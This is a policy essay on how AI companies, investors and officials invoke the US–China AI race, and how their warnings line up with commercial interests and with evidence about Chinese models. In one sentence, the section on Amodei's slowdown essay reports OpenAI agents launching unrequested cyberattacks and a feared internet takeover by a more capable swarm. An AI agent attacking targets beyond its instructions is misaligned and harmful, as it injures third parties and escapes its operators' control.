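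The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will not do everything the Pentagon wants in order to keep a contract. It is weaker evidence about the company's warnings on China, which never seem to have been in dispute. Because officials have called Anthropic a security risk, it might also have a new reason to sound patriotic. It published *2028*, its essay on competition with China, five days before the Washington court heard its case. But Amodei had been arguing for tighter chip controls for more than a year by then, so the lawsuit cannot explain that position.

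### Investors

Investors stand to gain from race talk if it brings lighter rules, faster construction or government customers. An investor with shares in several AI companies gets part of the benefit to each, and so has less reason than any single company to leave the campaigning to others.

Political disputes can also cause heavy losses. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) put investors' exposure to the dispute at $60 billion. It reported that venture capitalists used to avoid most start-ups that depended closely on government because they considered politics and procurement too volatile, but that many had abandoned this caution in recent years.

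A developer raising money may want officials to believe that Chinese laboratories are about to catch up, but investors may then wonder why they should pay for a lead that will soon disappear. The easiest way to satisfy both is to say that the lead is real but that the government must act to preserve it.

### Developers in Europe and China

European and Chinese developers can appeal to fear of foreign AI when they ask their own governments for money. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, and in February the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres.

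A European developer can warn about dependence on the United States as well as China. When the US government made Anthropic take two models offline worldwide, it gave European developers a strong argument for choosing a European supplier. Their main difficulty is that they still rely on American chips, so they could suffer if hostility between Europe and the United States led to restrictions.

Chinese developers gain from alarm in Beijing if it brings subsidies or keeps American companies out of the home market. But alarm in Washington can reduce their access to chips, and Beijing might stop them from selling their best models abroad. So they have reason to sound ambitious to their own officials and harmless to foreign customers. Bresnick says China already presents itself as the responsible country that offers the world cheap, open models.

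American and Chinese companies can also help each other's case without meaning to. Chinese officials can read an American developer's call to stay ahead of China, and a Chinese company asking for money can quote it. An American developer that doesn't sell in China gains from this only if the Chinese government's response alarms the US government.

### What each type of company would be expected to say

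The predictions below assume that companies care only about money. A company whose statements differ from its prediction may have other motives, or interests that the table leaves out. A company that sincerely believes what it says could easily match its prediction too.

| Type of company | Main gain from alarm | Main loss | Predicted message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Lighter rules, chip controls and limits on cheaper Chinese models | Government control over how they release and sell models | America is ahead, but only just, and must restrict China or free its own companies to keep the lead |
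| Cloud and platform companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon | Faster permits, more power and government customers | Foreign customers' trust | America must build faster and get its allies to use its technology |
| American open-weight developers, such as Reflection | Demand for alternatives to Chinese models | Limits on publishing powerful models | America needs open models of its own |
| Defence specialists, such as Palantir and Scale AI | Larger military contracts | Greater dependence on one customer | The military is adopting AI too slowly |
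| Nvidia | More data centres in the United States and allied countries | Chip sales to China | America wins when the world uses its chips, so export controls help China |
| Investors in several AI companies | Higher value across their holdings | Political disputes and cheap Chinese competition | America can keep its lead if the government doesn't get in the way |
| European developers | Subsidies and preference from public buyers | Access to American chips | Europe depends too much on foreign AI |
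| Chinese developers | State funding and a protected home market | American chips and foreign sales | Self-reliance at home, openness and cooperation abroad |

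## What AI developers have said about China and what they asked for

American technology companies have warned the US government about China since at least 2017. Nearly every well-known warning came with a request, and the requests have varied much more than the warnings.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China has launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
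| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Limits on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | China's plans and progress should worry all Americans | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | Website funded by Andreessen Horowitz | California's safety bill, SB 1047, would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
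| January 2025 | Scale AI | America must win the "AI War" | A five-point plan |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030 | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Chinese laboratories could catch up by 2028 | Tighter chip controls, action against the copying of models, promotion of American AI abroad |
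| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A Chinese lead would be a grave danger | A coordinated slowdown and no sales of powerful chips to China |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first | Laws on testing and on the pace of development, talks with China, continued chip controls |

Transformer collected most of the entries before 2026. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, and it argues in its article that Silicon Valley has overstated the race.

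### From a funding pitch to a policy list

Altman's pitch is the only one in the table that openly sought public money for the speaker's own company. He reportedly told intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep pace with China. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in the field by 2030, but the plan fell far short of a crash programme to build AGI. It alarmed other people too. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

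Senators called Zuckerberg in after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They were considering new rules for his company when he told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat".

The 2021 commission was a public body, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Transformer describes its membership as full of industry insiders. Some of its proposals would have brought AI companies more government business. Its proposal for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would have reduced sales for the American companies that make it.

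SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website urging Californians to oppose it. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

Scale AI published its full-page advertisement the day after President Trump's second inauguration. Transformer says it ran in *The Washington Post*, though accounts differ on the newspaper. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that whichever country put AI to military use fastest would win. Scale sells to the military, so it could profit if the government acted on Wang's warning.

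In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its comments on the planned AI Action Plan. The submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. Abiri quotes both it and Google's much less dramatic submission from the same month, which describes a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

### Anthropic's case for chip controls

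For almost two years, Anthropic's main request has been for export controls. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Amodei wrote in an essay, quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that export controls were "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". That June, his co-founder Jack Clark asked a House committee for stronger controls on computing power and for export restrictions on certain model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Clark (2025) added that without strong controls, the data centres for training frontier models could move abroad, as the solar-panel industry had.

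In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the essay proposed tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and keep adversaries out of them.

Anthropic makes its fullest argument in *2028*, its May 2026 paper. It starts from the premise that computing power matters more than any other ingredient of frontier AI and that China cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and training their own models on the answers of American models (distillation). It says that if Washington stopped all three practices, the United States might secure a lead of 12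 to 24 months.

The paper also argues that when two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before checking them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore treats a large American lead as a way to make AI safer. The campaign against SB 1047 argued almost the opposite, treating a safety rule as a threat to that lead.

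Like chip controls, the paper's other two requests would help Anthropic commercially. A law against distillation would protect its models from copying, and government promotion of American AI would help it sell abroad.

### A slowdown no longer than the American lead

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

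He proposed three steps:

- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping to remove legal obstacles;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify them.

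*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that in the second step, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad.

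These two requests are more consistent than they look, because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. Under Amodei's rule, they could delay by up to six months in total for extra safety work. If chip controls stretched the lead to 18 months, they could delay three times as long. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

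The third step is harder. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and suggests trading "throttling for pacing", which presumably means that the United States would relax some restrictions if China agreed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei instead wants to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Without an offer to relax those controls, it isn't clear what China would gain by agreeing.

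The November essay also rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. The two positions are compatible if he thinks such a pause is very unlikely.

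Critics attacked the September essay from opposite sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argued that the essay would help Beijing, while *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. Beijing also objected, according to *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

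### Whether the message changes with the request

If a company's account of China became more alarming whenever it wanted something, that would suggest the company was tailoring the account to its request. Facebook comes closest to this pattern. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. Two years later, when Facebook faced the prospect of American regulation, he described China as a threat. But China had published its AI plan in the meantime, so he also had a new reason to worry.

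OpenAI's requests to government have changed more than the claim about China it uses to support them. The company asked for money in 2017, and for electricity, government customers and copyright exemptions in 2025. Someone who sincerely believes that AI will decide the balance of power could easily see the race as relevant to all of these. But if a company cites China in support of every request, that doesn't help officials choose between them. Officials would need to know how much each request would add to the American lead and what everyone else would lose.

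Anthropic still asks for the same chip controls, but its view of whether competition with China allows a slowdown has changed. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he thought a slowdown was necessary, but that competition with China limited how large it could be.

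Both reasons he gave for changing his mind concern AI itself, and neither depends on a change in China. But Anthropic's business had also changed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by September the company was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. His stated reasons and the company's new circumstances both fit the timing of his change of mind.

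### Opposite policies from the same race

Companies that agree about the race with China want opposite policies, usually the ones that suit their businesses. Anthropic wants to keep American chips out of China, whereas Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among others, has also opposed stronger export controls. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main backers, so it has financial ties to both sides of the debate.

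The split over safety rules is similar. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies that would have to comply with new rules, says regulation helps China. Anthropic, which markets itself partly on safety, says a close race makes regulation harder and wants the government to require testing.

This is fairly strong evidence that commercial interests affect which policies companies advocate in response to the race. It doesn't show that anyone is lying or that the race is imaginary. Companies that ask for different policies can all be right that the race is real.

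The disagreement can help officials. In the model of biased advice described earlier, a government learns little from one supplier that always wants more spending. But two well-informed companies that want opposite decisions can each expose the weak points in the other's case. This works for chips, which Nvidia and Anthropic both know a great deal about. It works much less well for claims that both companies find useful, such as that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world.

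### Statements that cost the speaker something

A company gives better evidence of sincerity when its position costs it money. Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue as a result, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). Amodei cited this policy in answering the charge that he wanted chip controls for commercial reasons. "It's not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market," he said, arguing that Anthropic was applying the same policy to its own products.

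The answer is reasonable, though the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. If the lost sales came to $300 million a year, they would have been about 3 per cent of the $9 billion in annualised sales that Anthropic reached by the end of 2025. The ban may also have made it harder for Chinese competitors to distil its models.

Amodei took a different kind of risk in January 2026, when Trump was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei told an interviewer at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). American agencies were among Anthropic's customers, so criticizing the president's decision could have lost it business, which suggests that the company was not interested only in pleasing the government.

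The slowdown essays are the most disputed case. The slowdown they call for would seem to hurt Anthropic, which had the fastest-growing business and the most to lose from waiting. The November essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Critics reply that slowing everyone down benefits whoever is ahead. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes its industry's rules to serve itself. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks the public should not rely on the industry to restrain itself. He also doubts that the embedded evaluators would achieve much because, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to, they would not have the threat of serious government penalties behind them. In a newsletter the same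 day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

The reaction of Anthropic's competitors is some evidence against the idea that the plan only protects the leading company. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. If the plan's main effect were to keep Anthropic in the lead, we would expect its rivals to oppose it.

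But a joint slowdown could also benefit all the developers. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and if they all spent less, each could keep roughly the same market share at a lower cost. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This benefit makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also means their support is weaker evidence of sincerity.

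Chinese critics emphasise another kind of commercial advantage. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom Stan quotes, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. An analysis from Fudan University also looks for commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy papers.

Some American supporters of open models have made a related complaint. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outranked most American ones. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reports that these supporters blamed Anthropic in particular for pushing the Trump administration towards closed models. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amodei denied lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. The export restrictions on certain weights that Clark requested in 2025 could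 make it difficult to publish those weights openly, but they fall well short of a ban.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the widely read essay *Situational Awareness*, which called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. Shortly afterwards he put his own money into a new hedge fund that he started, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in others believing his forecast, but starting it also suggests that he believes the forecast himself.

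### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Companies could influence policy by persuading legislators to see AI their way, even without winning a particular vote. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looked for signs of this in six AI hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by the ideas they expressed. Industry witnesses and senators both often expressed three ideas. The first two were that AI will bring tremendous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests, so heavy regulation would be un-American or would help a rival.

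Senators sometimes dropped witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said a pause in AI development would not happen, although two witnesses at that hearing had signed a public letter calling for one.

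The evidence on China is weaker. Leach writes that industry witnesses linked AI to American values and that senators then took up the link. But in the main example, Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing about AI that reinforced the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, the industry witness who warned against China's approach to regulation, did not appear until the fifth. Senator Cory Booker also used a phrase about the AI genie being out of its bottle two hearings before an Nvidia executive did.

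Coons and Booker may have picked up these ideas from industry elsewhere, but Leach's quotations do not show that they did. The study also does not test whether senators would have thought differently after hearing from other people. It gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, where it says ten came from industry. Industry was very well represented on either count, so the subcommittee was likely to become familiar with companies' arguments.

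### Where the 2022 chip controls came from

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The year before, the National Security Commission on AI had asked for tighter controls on the equipment, so this is one of the closest matches between a request and a government decision.

It is a weak example of pressure from AI developers, because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, Anthropic was less than two years old, and chipmakers stood to lose sales. Transformer, citing *WIRED*, traces the work to a few officials with overlapping careers at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had also worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and had earlier given OpenAI $30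 million.

Chhabra later joined Anthropic. In December 2025 he told the Senate that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had not acted quickly or decisively enough to preserve America's lead, and he asked for more of a policy he had helped to create. Anthropic seems to have hired someone who already agreed with it, so his testimony is a better example of how people with certain views end up in certain jobs than of a company paying someone to adopt its views.

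Officials also had their own reasons for the controls. Phenomenal World (2025) presents them as continuing an antagonism towards China that began under Trump and that the pandemic strengthened by showing how much American industry depended on foreign supplies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 narrowed to China, including the fear that it would reach AGI first. According to Transformer, that fear grew mainly after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the controls. If so, AGI mattered less to the original decision than to later policies.

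All these people could cite China's public 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government would probably have noticed such a plan from a rival even if no American company had mentioned it.

The commission was less successful in getting military money. It asked for Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold, but the Pentagon's budget request for AI a little more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

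Chip policy later shifted in Nvidia's favour. Trump approved the H200 sales in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). By then some of his advisers, including Sriram Krishnan, rejected the idea that AGI was close. If no one is about to reach AGI, it makes more sense to sell American chips widely than to stop China from reaching it first. The two administrations talked about the same race but sided with different companies, each with those whose view of AI its officials already shared.

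### SB 1047 and the 2025 Action Plan

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, despite warnings that it would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of regulating models according to how people used them. The argument about China did not persuade a majority of legislators and, as far as his veto message shows, it did not persuade Newsom either. The industry may have influenced him more by reminding him of its importance to California's economy.

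The Action Plan of July 2025 matches industry requests much more closely. It set out to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage state AI laws and increase government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. OpenAI had asked for faster construction and more government use of AI four months earlier, along with a copyright exemption that it did not get.

The administration had chosen its direction before OpenAI wrote to it. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, nearly two months before the submission. In February Vice President J. D. Vance warned at a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. OpenAI's submission may have added useful details, but it can hardly have caused the policy.

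Companies may have had more influence through the people Trump appointed. David Sacks, who became the White House's chief adviser on AI, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, from Scale AI. All three already knew the industry's view without lobbyists explaining it. But they may have believed it before they could profit from it, and Trump may have picked them because he agreed with them.

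Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the argument that such officials and companies share, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice": that countries must give up safety oversight in order to win the race. The article does not try to settle whether there is a race. It asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there were one, which depends on three assumptions:

- moving faster for a while produces a lead that lasts;
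- safety rules slow innovation down substantially;
- the speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost.

Abiri rejects all three, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that weaker oversight makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI more likely. The second argument has the weakest support because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and findings about a rule that improved car engines may not apply to testing AI models.

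Abiri also says that the idea survives because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The article shows that both groups use the argument and that the argument is weak, but it doesn't measure how much the companies influenced what politicians did. One of its examples suggests that invoking China doesn't always work, even in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China, but it never became law.

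## How the race claims compare with the evidence about China

When an AI company warns that the United States could lose a race with China, it usually relies on some mixture of four claims:

- Chinese models are close behind American ones.
- The Chinese government is racing to build AGI.
- China's armed forces are adopting AI.
- Whoever leads will gain lasting dominance.

Public evidence supports at least the modest versions of the claims about models and the armed forces. The claim about the government's aims goes further than the evidence, and nobody can yet test the claim about dominance.

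### How far behind Chinese models are

Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). That month the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Both findings can be right, because a small difference in test scores can take months to make up.

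Researchers who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese models are behind American ones. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at irregular intervals, so there is rarely an earlier American model with exactly the same score. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is six months behind if we compare it with the weaker American model and three months behind if we compare it with the stronger one. If we draw a straight line between the two American scores to estimate when American models reached 150, the gap is about five months.

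The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Other estimates come from commentators, such as Graylin in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* and Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Kimi K3*, or from people in the industry. Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, quotes an unnamed Anthropic executive and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the testing site Arena. The Decoder reports an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute.

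| Who estimated | Period | What they compared | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–25 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | About 8 months |
| Graylin | Spring 2026 | Leading models of each country | 2–3 months |
| Anthropic executive | July 2026 | Claude and its Chinese competitors | 6–12 months |
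| Ion Stoica | July 2026 | Open models, especially Chinese ones, and the leaders | 2–3 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best closed models | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| AI Security Institute | 2026 | Open and leading models | 4–7 months |

The July estimates came after the news of Moonshot's Kimi K3 or just before it. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, K3 came first in a test of web-page coding in which people choose the result they prefer, with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would choose K3's work over Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

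K3 did much worse on other tests. It solved about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of expert mathematics questions, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at tasks such as developing cyberattacks. A company could truthfully quote the coding result to alarm officials or the mathematics result to reassure investors.

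Some people claimed more than the results supported. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fedasiuk was right that K3 had weakened the conventional view that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. But Mowshowitz thought K3 probably did better on tests than in practical use, partly because Moonshot ran every test at the model's maximum effort.

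Measuring in months can also make the gap seem to close faster than it does. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months, according to Epoch. The average lag used to be seven months. The two comparisons do not cover exactly the same models, but they suggest the difference in ability has hardly changed. American models have been improving faster than before, so the same difference now amounts to fewer months.

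The newest Chinese competitor is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot introduced on 23 October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives it 46 or 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index and puts it 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models. The gap to the best model is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in November. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, so the index has presumably become harder since.

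Together, these estimates suggest that the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American models on the market. Claims that China is close behind are accurate, but it has caught up only at particular tasks.

AI companies have not consistently exaggerated this threat. The Anthropic executive's estimate of 6 to 12 months gave the United States a longer lead than most independent estimates did. Experts had also underestimated China, since analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). During the missile gap, by contrast, Americans overestimated the Soviet Union. Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have, whereas several leading Chinese AI figures said at a Beijing event earlier in 2026 that China was still clearly behind. Outsiders can also download and test Moonshot's models, but they had no such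 access to Soviet missiles.

### Whether China can draw level

Anthropic's forecast that Chinese laboratories could catch up by 2028 depends heavily on computing power, where the American lead is much larger. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay carried by QOSHE, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent.

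The United States also spends far more on AI than China does. Stanford put American private investment at $285.9 billion. China's national AI fund is 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, although that excludes spending by Chinese companies.

Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones given how little computing power their developers have. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented chips and copying. In September 2026 three American security agencies supported the copying claim, accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

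Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, thinks copying explains much less. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that most laboratories distil one another's models. The explanation matters because a laboratory with better ideas of its own could overtake the leader, while one that learns mainly by copying can stay close but can't easily overtake, since it needs the leader's model to exist first.

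Graylin also argues that chip controls have failed, because the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening them. That doesn't follow, since the gap might have narrowed even more without them. Late in 2026, there were signs that limited access to chips does hold Chinese companies back. EconoTimes reports that new American limits on computing power could delay the next model from the Chinese company Z.ai into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer.

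China has advantages too. According to Graylin, it adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and produces about half of the world's AI researchers. Anthropic made its forecast conditional on Washington failing to act, and Washington has since acted on some of the company's requests, so even the events of 2028 may not show whether the forecast was sound.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

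Beijing wants to lead in AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) says Beijing has made this a national priority and is "targeting global dominance". But a country can try to lead in AI without racing to build AGI, and the evidence of an AGI race is much weaker.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the China specialist Kristy Loke dispute the claim that China is racing to build AGI. They say most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

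The government has instead promoted the use of AI throughout the economy, especially through its AI+ Initiative. In August 2025 the State Council set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. That October, in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party called for carrying out the initiative in full. These documents show that the government emphasises adoption, but they don't rule out AGI as a further aim. A country could pursue both, and wide use of AI would bring in money and data that help to build better models.

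Some Chinese companies say they want AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called it the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also described AGI as his company's goal in interviews with the Chinese publication 36Kr. An American executive who says that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI is therefore right, but would be wrong to treat these companies' ambitions as the government's plan.

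Graylin says Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that Beijing knew little about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. He adds that the state can still direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is harder to interpret. After Washington allowed the sales, Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying the chips, and the US commerce secretary's remarks suggested that none had been sold by spring 2026. A government that expected AGI within a couple of years would presumably want as many good chips as it could get. But a government might refuse them if it expected a long contest and feared that Washington would cut off the supply later.

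Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him and largely agrees, noting that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Its conclusion covers only China's public statements and behaviour. A secret state programme is possible, but one large enough to compete with the American companies would be difficult to hide because of the chips and electricity it would need.

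The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI is therefore overstated. Leopold Aschenbrenner's version in *Situational Awareness* was more careful than many later ones. He wrote that China would be formidable "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised for AGI, which doesn't imply that it had.

### What China's armed forces are buying

The evidence of official intent is better in military AI. He and Heeks describe the Chinese military's shift towards "intelligentized warfare" and cite Chinese military experts who call AI a focal point of competition between major powers.

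Procurement records show that the Chinese military is buying AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The two studies counted different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the buying has grown. Contract notices also don't show whether the equipment works, and the most secret purchases probably never appear in them.

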